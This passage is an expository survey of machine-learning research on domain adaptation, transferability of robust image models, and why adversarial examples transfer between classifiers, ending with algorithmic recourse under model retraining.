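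"Adversarial" here refers to the competition between the two networks. Nobody alters an input to mislead a finished model, and the trained model may be as vulnerable to adversarial examples as any other network. A reader who knows adversarial training from attack research could easily misread the phrase "adversarially trained for a new domain".

Matching the features does not guarantee success. Suppose half the email in each domain is spam. The extractor might give the new user's spam the same features as the current users' ordinary email, and the new user's ordinary email the same features as the current users' spam. The source error and the distance could then both be 0 while the model misclassified all of the new user's email, and λ, measured on the features, would be 1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that adaptation can fail even when the distance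 between the input distributions is zero.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a measurement in which the best joint error was much higher on features from a domain-adversarial network than on those from an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50. The adversarial method had reduced one term of the bound while increasing another.

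### How researchers score transferability

In this literature, "transferability" means how useful features or a pre-trained model are for another task or domain. The idea goes back to the early theory of adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues described a good feature representation as crucial in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, a forerunner of their 2009 paper.

The simplest measure of transfer is accuracy on the target task after further training. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measures this in two ways. Fixed-feature transfer keeps the pre-trained network unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its features. Full-network transfer starts from the pre-trained parameters and updates all of them. The fixed-feature score is a better measure of what the network had already learned, because full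 fine-tuning can replace poor features with better ones.

Xu and colleagues also use a relative score, which is the lowest target loss that fine-tuning can reach minus the model's source loss. A lower score is meant to be better, but a higher source loss also lowers the score. Suppose there is no fine-tuning and the correct output is always 4 in the source domain and always 2 in the target domain. A model trained without restrictions outputs 4, so it has a source loss of 0, a target loss of 2 and a relative score of 2. A model restricted to outputting 0 has a source loss of 4, a target loss of 2 and a relative score of −2. The restricted model's score is better by 4 points, although the model does worse in the source domain and no better in the target domain.

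### Whether robust models transfer better

Salman and colleagues compared how well standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks transfer to 12 image classification datasets. Robust models might transfer worse, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images and earlier work had found that more accurate ImageNet models transfer better. But robust networks also seem to learn features closer to those people use, which could help transfer. The table gives four of the results, as accuracy on the target dataset.

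| Target dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full network, standard | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |

With fixed features, the robust networks had the higher average on all 12 datasets, though the difference on some was only a fraction of a point. With full fine-tuning, they did clearly better on eight datasets, with no significant difference on the other four. Robust networks were also better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects in photographs.

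When Salman and colleagues compared networks of different architectures at the same level of robustness, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. But robustness could outweigh a large loss of accuracy. In one architecture, the standard network scored 73.66% on ImageNet and 96.08% on CIFAR-10 after transfer, while a highly robust version scored 56.78% and 97.27%.

For this comparison, Salman and colleagues chose the best level of robustness separately for each dataset, so somebody who used a single level for every task could not expect the same gains. They selected the level with one set of training runs and measured accuracy with another, to guard against lucky choices. The best ε, the size of perturbation used in training, was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most other datasets. They suspect that coarse images tolerate more robustness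 because telling the classes apart does not depend on fine detail. When they shrank all the images to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the results on the other datasets were much like those on CIFAR. They considered this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

Xu and colleagues argue that robustness is not the cause of better transfer. In their theoretical example, the source and target data lie on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, and an attacker can push inputs off it. A model's behaviour off the surface determines its robustness but does not affect its error in either domain, so the model can become more or less robust without transferring any better or worse. This proves that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer, though real networks may behave differently from such an extreme example.

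Their own explanation is regularisation, meaning restrictions on training that keep a model simpler. They prove that allowing a smaller range of feature extractors lowers an upper bound on the relative score described above. Under some conditions adversarial training acts as such a restriction, which could account for the results of Salman and colleagues. They also report that more robust models sometimes transferred worse in experiments from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers.

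The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Salman and colleagues showed that adversarial training with a well-chosen ε often produces a better starting point, but did not establish why. If Xu and colleagues are right, a developer who wants only better transfer could use a form of regularisation that takes less compute. Accuracy on the target task is a better test of this than their relative score, which regularisation can improve without lowering the target loss.

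Neither paper is about adversarial transferability, although an attack researcher could easily read "robust models transfer better" as a claim that examples made on robust models mislead other models more often. Goodfellow and colleagues found something like this in 2014, but their result concerns inputs passed between fully trained models, so it doesn't support either side of the dispute over pre-training.

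### "Source", "target" and two kinds of transfer

The two fields share much of their vocabulary, and each word changes meaning between them.

| Word | Domain adaptation and transfer learning | Research on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The domain or task a model learned from | Sometimes, the model on which the attacker made the example |
| Target | The domain or task on which the model must work | The model under attack, or the wrong label the attacker wants |
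| Adversarial | Trained against a discriminator | Altered to mislead a model |
| Transfer | Reuse of learned knowledge | An altered input's success on another model |

In a 2016 footnote, Papernot and colleagues distinguish adversarial transferability from knowledge transfer, which they describe as "techniques designed to transfer the generalization knowledge learned by a model" f to "another model f′". Both kinds of transfer therefore run from one model to another, but what is transferred differs. Pan and Yang define transfer by a difference in domain or task, so they would not count a copy of a model that does the same task in the same domain as transfer learning.

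Papernot and colleagues' attack involves both kinds of transfer. It trains a surrogate on the target model's answers, which the paper calls knowledge transfer. Adversarial examples then transfer from the surrogate to the target model, so the "source" of the knowledge is also the "target" of the attack.

The vocabulary was still unsettled in 2025 and 2026. *Defense That Attacks* uses "source" for the surrogate. Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues give "cross-domain" two different meanings, neither of which is domain adaptation.

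### One paper that measures both kinds of transfer

In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define both properties and argue that each indicates the other. If they are right, a developer could use adversarial examples to choose a pre-trained model, and an attacker could choose a surrogate by how well its knowledge transfers.

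They use "source model" for a pre-trained model and "target model" for one trained directly on the target domain. The target model is called the reference model below, because it is not always the model under attack. In some experiments, they make adversarial examples on the target model and give them to the source models.

Knowledge transferability is the lowest loss that a pre-trained model can reach on the target task with a new final layer. The theory assumes that the rest of the model stays fixed and that the new layer is affine, meaning that it multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants.

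The main measure of adversarial transferability, α₁, compares two attacks of equal size on a model g. One uses the perturbation r_f made on another model f, and the other uses r_g, made on g itself:

α₁ = E[ℓ(g(x), g(x + r_f)) / ℓ(g(x), g(x + r_g))].

Here ℓ measures how far the output moves. If the transferred perturbation moves g's output by 3 and g's own perturbation moves it by 10, the ratio is 0.3. With a ratio of 0.3, the predicted label might or might not change, so α₁ is not comparable with a fooling rate or an attack success rate, although Liang and colleagues loosely describe it as showing how often an attack transfers.

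The other measure, α₂, concerns direction. Suppose two random inputs are perturbed using f. Let c_f be the cosine similarity between the changes in f's two outputs, and let c_g be the same quantity for g's outputs. Then α₂² is the average of c_f × c_g over pairs of inputs. It is high if the pairs of inputs that the attack affects in similar directions in f are also affected in similar directions in g.

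An example from the paper shows why α₁ is not enough. One model outputs x². The other outputs x² when x is positive and −x² when x is negative. For inputs between −1 and 1, the best attack on either model pushes x away from zero, so attacks transfer perfectly and α₁ is 1. But for negative x the outputs move in opposite directions, and α₂ is 0. No affine layer can turn one model into the other. Under squared-error loss, the best affine layer outputs ⅓, the average of x², whatever the second model outputs. For inputs between 0 and 2, the models are identical, both measures equal 1, and knowledge transfers perfectly.

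### From attacks to knowledge in three theorems

The argument links attacks to gradients, gradients to outputs, and outputs to success on the task. The first theorem shows that an affine layer can at best match one model's gradients to another's with a remaining mismatch of √(1 − q), relative to the size of the gradients. Here q lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far and in which directions attacks move the two models' outputs. With q = 0.75, for example, the mismatch is half the size of the gradients. The result assumes a smooth, convex loss and perturbations so small that the models respond almost linearly. It also requires every independent direction of attack, whereas α₁ and α₂ use only the most damaging one.

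According to the second theorem, if the difference between two models is smooth, similar gradients imply similar outputs and vice versa. This link is much looser. The two sides of each inequality may involve slightly different data distributions, and one inequality contains a factor of 3n, where n is the number of values in an input. For a 32 × 32 colour image, that factor is 9,216. In the other inequality, an error term remains even when the gradients match perfectly, and it disappears only if the distribution is allowed to move by as much as the radius of the data.

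The third theorem replaces the reference model's outputs with the true labels. This changes the transfer loss by at most the reference model's error, so the guarantee is weak when the reference model is poor. But developers use transfer learning because they have few target labels, and a reference model trained on few labels will often be poor. Liang and colleagues say this about the reference model in their main image experiment.

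The argument applies most directly to attacks made on the reference model and then used on the pre-trained one. For attacks in the other direction, the theory may support an inference only one way, depending on which model has more outputs.

### How well the measures predict transfer

In the main image experiment, Liang and colleagues trained five architectures on CIFAR-10, then retrained the last layer of each on STL10, another set of labelled photographs. They used a ResNet18 trained directly on STL10 to make adversarial examples, which they gave to the five pre-trained models.

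| Pre-trained model | Accuracy on STL10 after transfer | α₁, iterative attack | α₁, single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.30% | 0.346 | 0.279 |
| LeNet | 45.65% | 0.324 | 0.614 |
| AlexNet | 55.09% | 0.337 | 0.803 |
| ResNet18 | 76.60% | 0.538 | 1.000 |
| ResNet50 | 77.92% | 0.614 | 0.962 |

(The paper swaps the names LeNet and AlexNet between its two tables. The rows here follow the accuracies.)

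A developer who chose the model with the highest α₁ would have picked one of the two ResNets, the best choices. The same was true in four further tests with other attacks and perturbation sizes. When measured with the iterative attack, α₁ did not help to choose among the other three models, because the worst of them had the highest value. The reference model was also a ResNet, so α₁ may partly reflect similar architecture. The experiment also does not show that α₁ predicts transfer better than accuracy on CIFAR-10 would.

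The team also tested BERT, a pre-trained language model. They fine-tuned copies on four kinds of text and then transferred them to classifying film reviews. The copy trained on other film reviews reached 89.34% with an α₁ of 0.743, while the one trained to detect fake news reached 84.06% with an α₁ of 0.028. The four copies ranked in the same order on both measures. However, the team updated every layer of BERT, so the theorems about a fixed model with a new affine layer do not cover this result.

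Liang and colleagues tested the inference from knowledge to attacks by varying the mix of animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-10 training data. The task was to classify vehicles from STL10, and this time they made the adversarial examples on the pre-trained models. As the training data became more similar to the target data, accuracy after transfer rose from 45.00% to 81.84%, but α₁ rose only from 0.310 to 0.358.

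For individual images, the correlation between α₁ and the transfer loss was −0.06, where a strong link would give a value near −1. The team attributes this to noise in the single-image measurements. Averaging removes such noise, and across the five model averages the correlation between accuracy and α₁ is about 0.95. But five points are very few, and the models differ along a single scale that the team set in advance. In the main image experiment, the image-by-image correlation was −0.51 for the iterative attack and −0.57 for the single-step one. The measure may therefore help someone choose between models, but it is little help in predicting which images a model will get right.

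All these results are correlations, and a third factor, such as the general quality of a network, could produce them. Another experiment changed adversarial transferability directly, by fine-tuning pre-trained models with a penalty for gradients similar to the reference model's. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 2, α₁ fell from 0.394 to 0.370 and accuracy after transfer fell from 73.91% to 71.62%. At a weight of 5, both recovered slightly. The two moved together, which is better evidence of a connection than the comparison of architectures, but the changes are small, and the penalty may have harmed the features in ways unrelated to attacks.

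## Whether transfer across models is a form of generalisation

Researchers who write that adversarial examples "generalise" to other models may be making either of two claims. The formal claim is that an attacker fits a perturbation to some models and tries it on others, just as a developer fits a model to some examples and tests it on others. The causal claim is that models that generalise well on the same task learn similar functions and therefore share errors. Either claim could be true without the other, so they need separate evidence.

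### Models in the place of examples

In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) state the formal claim as an analogy, which they credit to earlier work by Dong and colleagues.

| | Training a model | Making an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm adjusts | The parameters | The input |
| What it fits them to | Training examples | Surrogate models |
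| What tests the result | New examples | Target models |
| Aim | Low loss | High loss |

If the analogy holds, methods that help models generalise should also help adversarial examples transfer. Lin and colleagues borrowed two such methods. One is Nesterov's method, a refinement of momentum that computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would carry the image, instead of at its current position.

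The second is data augmentation, in which developers enlarge a training set with altered copies of its examples. Its counterpart is "model augmentation". If a transformation T barely changes the loss of a model f, then g(x) = f(T(x)) can serve as an additional surrogate without further training. Here, T multiplies every pixel value by ½, ¼, ⅛ or 1/16. Earlier checks found the loss stable for factors from 0.1 to 1.3, so the darkest copy, at 1/16, falls outside the tested range. Combined with two earlier techniques, the method misled adversarially trained target models 93.5% of the time on average.

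This success shows that the analogy is a good source of ideas. It is weaker evidence that the analogy is correct, because a better search method might help an attacker for other reasons. The extra "models" also share every parameter with the original, so they provide little evidence about how a separately trained network would respond.

### Average loss over a population of models

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into mathematics. Whereas R(f, P) averages a fixed model's loss over inputs, they average the loss on a fixed input over models. With the notation slightly rearranged, let Π be a distribution of models, x′ an altered input and y its true label. Then

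S(x′) = E[L(f, x′, y)], with f drawn from Π,

is the average loss that x′ causes across the whole population of models. The attacker can't compute S, but can compute the average over N surrogates f₁, …, f_N:

Ŝ(x′) = (1/N) × [L(f₁, x′, y) + … + L(f_N, x′, y)].

The attacker picks the x′ within distance ε of the original image that makes Ŝ as large as possible. Let x\* be the input within that distance that makes S as large as possible. The transferability error is the difference

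TE = S(x\*) − S(x′).

The error is zero when the attacker has found the best input available. Because x′ does at least as well as x\* on the surrogates, x′ can do worse on the population only if Ŝ and S differ. The error is therefore at most twice the largest gap between Ŝ and S on any input. Learning theorists use the generalisation gap in a similar way.

A small transferability error does not mean a high transfer rate. If no perturbation of size ε is very effective across the population, S(x\*) is low, and an attack that fools almost none of the models can have a transferability error of zero.

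### Vulnerability and diversity

For squared loss, Yao and colleagues split the error into

TE = S(x\*) − (f̄(x′) − y)² − Var[f(x′)],

where f̄(x′) is the average output of the models in Π on x′ and Var is the variance of their outputs. They call the second term "vulnerability" and the third "diversity". Both reduce the error, so they recommend surrogates that are individually strong and differ from one another.

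The formula supports the recommendation less directly than it seems to. Its variance is over the population Π, which stays the same whichever surrogates the attacker picks. A higher variance also doesn't always help the attacker. Suppose the correct output is 1 and a negative output counts as an error. On one altered image every model outputs −0.4, which gives a vulnerability of 1.96 and a diversity of 0. On another, half the models output −0.9 and half output 0.1. The average output is still −0.4, but the diversity is 0.25, so the average loss rises to 2.21 and the transferability error falls. The second image therefore does better by the formula's measure, even though it misleads only half the models and the first misleads all of them.

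Diversity among the surrogates mattered little in experiments. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three image collections, using six architectures, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of regularisation. They used up to 18 of them in one attack on a separately trained ResNet-18. Success rose with the number of surrogates, as the analogy predicts, but the variance was roughly ten times smaller than the loss in one set of tests and about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability in another. They note that some attackers have improved transfer by making surrogates more varied, and others by reducing differences between their gradients. They attribute this to a trade-off between the two terms, but because their theory fits both results, it gives an attacker little guidance.

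### What the bound guarantees

The main theorem limits the transferability error without requiring the attacker to know S. With probability at least 1 − δ,

TE ≤ 4C + √[(18γβ²/N) × ln(2^(2+1/γ) × H^(1/α) / δ)].

Here β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). H measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another. It equals 1 if they are independent and is larger otherwise.

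C measures how differently the surrogates can respond to the same input. Imagine tossing a coin for each surrogate, then searching for one input that causes a high loss on the "heads" models and a low loss on the "tails" models. In symbols, C is the average over all coin tosses of

max over x of (1/N) × [σ₁L(f₁, x, y) + … + σ_N L(f_N, x, y)],

where σᵢ is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. If losses run from 0 to 1 and such an input exists for every split of the surrogates, C is 0.5. It is much smaller when inputs that mislead one surrogate usually mislead the others. The equivalent quantity in learning theory, Rademacher complexity, measures how well a family of models can fit random labels.

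For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that C is at most a constant divided by √N. The constant includes the product of the sizes of the weights in each layer, so smaller weights give a tighter bound. In their experiments, the attack was most effective with a moderate cap on the weights, which reduced average accuracy to 77.85%, compared with 92.05% for the tightest cap and 80.45% for the loosest. Too much regularisation is similarly harmful in ordinary training.

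The bound is too loose to guarantee anything in the experiments. With 18 independent surrogates, β = 1, δ = 0.05 and α = 2, the square root is about 3.1, but the transferability error can't exceed 1 when losses run from 0 to 1. Even with the most favourable α, an attacker would need more than 90 independent surrogates to bring the square root below 1, and the bound adds 4C to that. Many bounds in learning theory are similarly loose for large networks, so this doesn't refute the analogy, but the theorem can't explain why attacks with a few surrogates succeed.

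### Which population, and who does the sampling

The formal claim assumes that the attacker fits the perturbation to some models, tests it on others, and draws both groups from the same population. The first two assumptions describe what attackers do, but the third is much less certain.

Researchers have not agreed on what the population of models is. A camera and the places where people use it give some meaning to "the distribution of photographs", although that is also an idealisation. A distribution of models depends on which architectures engineers invent, which datasets they like and which networks they publish. Yao and colleagues suggest using all models with a low error rate on the task, but this doesn't determine how likely each one is. The theorem holds for any Π, so it gives no basis for choosing one. A good average over Π is also weak evidence about the particular company's model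 that an attacker targets.

Available models are also few and share training data. The theorem allows for the resulting dependence through H, so it is more general than most learning theory, which requires independent examples. But how dependent the surrogates are varies with the definition of Π. Suppose every surrogate learned from the same images but started from different random weights. If Π contains only networks trained on those images, the surrogates can be independent draws and H is 1, but the result does not cover a target model trained on other images. Expanding Π to include networks trained on other images extends the result to that target, but it makes the surrogates dependent and increases H.

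Yao and colleagues give a simplified example in which some surrogates have fixed parameters and the rest have random ones. If the fixed share stays the same as the number of surrogates, N, grows, their estimate of the bound never shrinks to zero. It does shrink to zero if the number of fixed surrogates grows more slowly than N. They leave open which case describes real networks.

Finally, attackers choose their surrogates. The theorem allows any method of searching for x′, because it covers every input at once. It also allows surrogates to depend on one another, but each must individually be a draw from Π. An attacker who always uses ResNet-50 because it has worked before is not sampling from Π. That choice may well improve the attack, but the theorem does not explain why. The bound therefore answers the objection about dependence in principle, but does not answer the other two.

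The most common transfer experiment uses a single surrogate. In the analogy, the attacker has trained on one example and expects the result to hold for others. This would work for a developer only if the training examples were nearly identical. Goodfellow and colleagues came close to this situation with twelve networks that differed only in their random choices during training. Adversarial examples made to mislead all twelve jointly produced an error rate of 91.1% in the networks' combined prediction, compared with 87.9% for those made on just one. One surrogate was nearly as good as twelve because the networks were so similar. The causal claim, unlike the formal one, is meant to explain that similarity.

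### Similar weights, similar mistakes

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With m = 0.1 and n = 784, changing each pixel by only 0.25 moves the score by 19.6.

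Now suppose a second linear model has weights of the same size, and their signs agree with the first model's on 75% of the pixels. The perturbation pushes the second model's score in the intended direction on 588 pixels and in the opposite direction on 196, so the score moves by 9.8. That may be enough to cause an error in the second model too. If the signs agreed on only half the pixels, the effects would cancel. A large enough perturbation can therefore work on the second model even if its direction is only roughly right for that model.

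To explain why the weights would be similar, Goodfellow and colleagues propose that neural networks resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. This classifier, they say, has much the same weights whichever part of the data it is trained on, "simply because machine learning algorithms are able to generalize". On this account, generalisation across data would cause transfer across models.

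They tested this proposal by comparing the models' wrong labels. On examples that both the deep network and the classifier compared with it got wrong, the linear classifier gave the same label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network, which is far from linear, did so 54.3% of the time. If wrong labels were random, two models would agree about 11% of the time, because there are nine wrong digits to choose from.

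The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% fits the proposal. The 54.3% is harder to interpret. The RBF network also agreed with the linear classifier 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues take as a sign that its behaviour is partly linear. Another possibility is that some digits are easy to confuse, so that any two classifiers that mislabel a 4 will often both call it a 9. They don't report how often the classifiers agree on ordinary mistakes, which would have been a useful comparison. They also accept that linearity does not explain all the shared errors.

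The experiment didn't vary the training data, so it didn't test whether different parts of the data produce the same weights. The 2013 experiment with two halves of MNIST suggests that the weights are only partly the same, since transfer was much weaker between models trained on different halves than between models trained on the same half.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

If networks share mistakes because they have learned the same useful patterns, an attack should work by changing patterns that help them classify ordinary images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

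"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function φ that gives each input a number. For labels y of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × φ(x) is positive, meaning that φ(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker adds a change r to each input, chosen within a size limit to make y × φ(x + r) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two, since either kind of feature lowers the loss.

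To see whether attacks change such features, they altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a new class t, then labelled it t. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. In one version t was random, so the visible content of an image was almost no help in predicting its label. In the other, t depended on the original class, for example as the next class on the list. A network that learned from the visible content would label every ordinary image with the next class and get all of them wrong.

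In both versions, the new network scored well above chance on ordinary test images. It could have learned to do this only from the small perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of class t. Ilyas and colleagues infer that adversarial examples transfer because two independently trained networks are likely to learn the same non-robust features.

The perturbations came from a network trained on correctly labelled images, so the new network may have learned some of what the first one had learned. Such knowledge transfer through the training data would still support the causal claim, provided that the transferred information was about real images.

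Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, using an adversarially trained network to build images meant to contain only robust features. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, their network's accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They conclude that images built this way still contain non-robust features, so the two kinds of feature are harder to separate than the original experiment suggested.

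### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran and Goh raised different problems, and Ilyas and colleagues discuss both. Goh pointed out that a feature can meet the definition of "useful but non-robust" if it is the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. For example, the sum might combine a measure of how visible an animal's ears are with a measure of a faint pattern unrelated to any class. An attack could reverse the total by changing only the faint pattern. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition permits this but argue that their experiment rules it out, because if the attacks had changed only useless patterns, the new network would have learned nothing that helped with ordinary images.

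Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful features. A network trained on them with their new labels did not generalise to ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say they never claimed that their theory covers every case.

Crawford and colleagues call these examples "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses of one particular set of parameters, and studied how common they are. To identify them, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks respond as if the image had changed class, and a value near 0 means they barely respond.

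By this measure, an example is a bug if it doesn't transfer, so citing the measure as proof that bugs don't transfer would be circular. Crawford and colleagues therefore checked the examples in other ways. A network trained on relabelled examples made specifically not to transfer did not generalise, which agrees with Nakkiran's result. They also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images at random, as they had with the images during training.

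| Label given by the attacked network | Ordinary attack, before | Ordinary attack, after | Made not to transfer, before | Made not to transfer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's label | 100.0% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 3.9% |
| The original label | 0.0% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 85.7% |

Ordinary adversarial examples still worked after these changes, but most of the non-transferring ones stopped working even on the network they were made for. So the kind of example that transfers between networks also contains patterns useful for ordinary images and survives a flip or a crop. This is the best evidence here for the causal claim, because it comes from comparing transferring examples with non-transferring ones.

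A sizeable share of the successful examples were bugs when the perturbations were small, but most changed useful features when the perturbations were larger. This may partly explain why the lengthened perturbations of 2013 transferred so much better than the shortest ones. Crawford and colleagues regard the two kinds of example as ends of a continuous scale. Their additional networks had the same architecture and training method as the attacked one, so their results are weaker evidence about transfer to a network of another design.

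### How much two models have in common

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the similarity between models more directly. They looked for many perturbations of one image, all at right angles to one another, that each misled the surrogate. These perturbations can deviate from the gradient's direction. If each keeps at least a fraction *a* of the gradient's effect, there can be up to 1/*a*² of them, so a fraction of one-fifth allows up to 25.

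For two fully connected MNIST networks, an average of 44.28 directions per image misled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also misled the target model. Random mixtures of the directions misled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target model 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred on average, although random mixtures still misled the target model 63% of the time.

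They also measured how far an image must move before each model changes its label. In the direction of the attack, the average distance for a standard network was 1.64, and the boundaries of two such networks were only 0.32 apart. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63. An attacker allowed to move the image 5 units therefore went well past both boundaries. The boundaries were also close in harmless directions, such as from a picture of one digit towards a picture of another.

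In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues made a perturbation without using any model. They computed the average image of the 3s and of the 7s in MNIST, then shifted every 3 and 7 a distance of 4 towards the average of the other class.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
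| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

People could still read the digits easily, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. Because no surrogate was involved, the shared errors must come from something all four models had learned from the data. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a shift will mislead a model some of the time if the model's final layer relies on the difference between the class averages and its earlier layers roughly preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition, and it made the fewest errors.

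### Two accurate models that share no weakness

The causal claim would be strongest if good generalisation guaranteed shared errors. Yao and colleagues discuss a lemma by Yang and colleagues (2021) that seems to say this. If two models each have an error rate of at most e on ordinary data, and the distribution of altered inputs differs from that of ordinary inputs by at most ρ, the models disagree on at most 2e + ρ of the altered inputs. (ρ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.)

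However, successful attacks make ρ large. Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% on ordinary images and 95% on altered ones. The probability of the event "this model is wrong" then differs by 0.93 between the two distributions, so ρ is at least 0.93. The lemma allows the models to disagree on up to 97% of the altered images, so it barely constrains them. Accuracy on ordinary images is little evidence of how models behave on inputs that are very rare among those images.

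Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which transfer fails. They started with a linear and a quadratic model that distinguished 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and found that more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they changed two pixels in the centre of each image, giving them values with the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s.

The product a × b now identifies the digit perfectly. The quadratic model can use it, but the linear model can't, because it computes w₁a + w₂b. For a 7, that sum is w₁ + w₂ when both pixels are 1 and −(w₁ + w₂) when both are −1. If the two versions are equally common, the sum averages 0 for 7s, and the same is true for 3s, so the linear model has to rely on the pen strokes.

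The table gives invented scores for a single 7 at each stage of this experiment. The linear model outputs "7" if the stroke score is positive, and the quadratic model outputs "7" if a × b is positive.

| Image | Stroke score | a, b | Linear model | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3 | 1, 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Strokes altered | −1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 7 |
| One centre pixel flipped | 3 | 1, −1 | 7 | 3 |
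| Both alterations | −1 | 1, −1 | 3 | 3 |

Each attack misleads only the model it was made for, and an attacker who wants to mislead both has to combine them. (Tramèr and colleagues describe the attack on the quadratic model as flipping the sign of the two centre pixels, but flipping both would leave the product unchanged.)

Both models generalise to new images from the same source and both are easy to attack, but adversarial examples don't transfer between them because the models have no feature in common. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether the same happens with any real dataset, but the case shows that generalisation does not guarantee transfer.

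Transfer does not require generalisation either. Two identical copies of a network that had memorised random labels would respond to every perturbation in the same way, although neither could predict the label of a new image. In *Meet You Halfway*, BenShmuel (2022) tries to derive both transfer and generalisation from one account of training, and therefore has to assume that training on natural data leads different networks to much the same solution.

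### Whether one word is enough

The formal claim justifies the phrase "generalisation over models" when an attacker fits a perturbation to a sample of models and tests it on others from a stated population. Few experiments meet this standard. A researcher who tests 1,000 altered images on one target model has a large sample of images but only one model. If half the images succeed, the standard error of about 1.6 percentage points measures uncertainty about the success rate of other images on that model, not about the success rate on other models.

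The causal claim has good support in image classification, where many adversarial examples transfer because networks have learned the same fragile but useful patterns. Generalisation is therefore a common cause of transfer, which is a reason to keep separate words for them. If both had the same name, nobody could describe the quadratic and linear models above or test whether one property leads to the other. Liang and colleagues likewise had to measure the transfer of attacks and the transfer of knowledge separately to test whether one predicts the other.

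An author can use "generalise" clearly for both changes by naming what generalises and over what, as in "the model generalises to new images" and "the perturbation generalises to new models". "The attack generalises" doesn't tell the reader which change is meant. The difference matters, for example, with "doubly universal" perturbations, which were often much more successful on new images than on new networks.

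## Cases in which the data and the model both change

A bank that retrains its lending model on this year's applications changes its data and, as a result, its model. Researchers have several names for this, most of which refer to only one of the two changes.

### Advice that has to survive retraining

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to reverse an automated decision. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, give the example of a model that rejects a loan application from somebody who earns £50,000. The advice might be that the model would accept the same application with an income of £55,000. The altered application x′ is called a counterfactual explanation. Ideally, it is the cheapest change that reverses the decision:

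minimise c(x, x′) subject to M(x′) = 1,

where x is the original application, c is the cost of the change, M is the model and 1 means approval. Szegedy and colleagues set almost the same problem when they looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that popular recourse methods can return explanations indistinguishable from adversarial examples. An applicant, however, really does have to earn the extra £5,000, and by then the bank may be using another model.

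Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) call such an update a "model shift" in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. They train a model M₁ on the initial data and find recourse for people it rejects. They then train M₂ on shifted data and check whether it accepts the same altered applications. They use the shifted data only to train M₂, so the input stays the same and the model changes, as in the 2013 experiment on "cross training-set generalization". The share of recommendations that M₂ accepts is a transfer rate, but here everyone wants it to be high.

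Advice that asks for the smallest change is fragile because it moves the applicant only just past M₁'s decision boundary. Suppose a model adds up two features, each with a weight of 1, and approves totals of at least 4. An applicant who scores 1 on both features can get approval by raising the first to 3. If retraining lowers both weights to 0.9, the total becomes 3.6 and the new model rejects the application. Raising the first feature to 3.45 would have been enough for both models.

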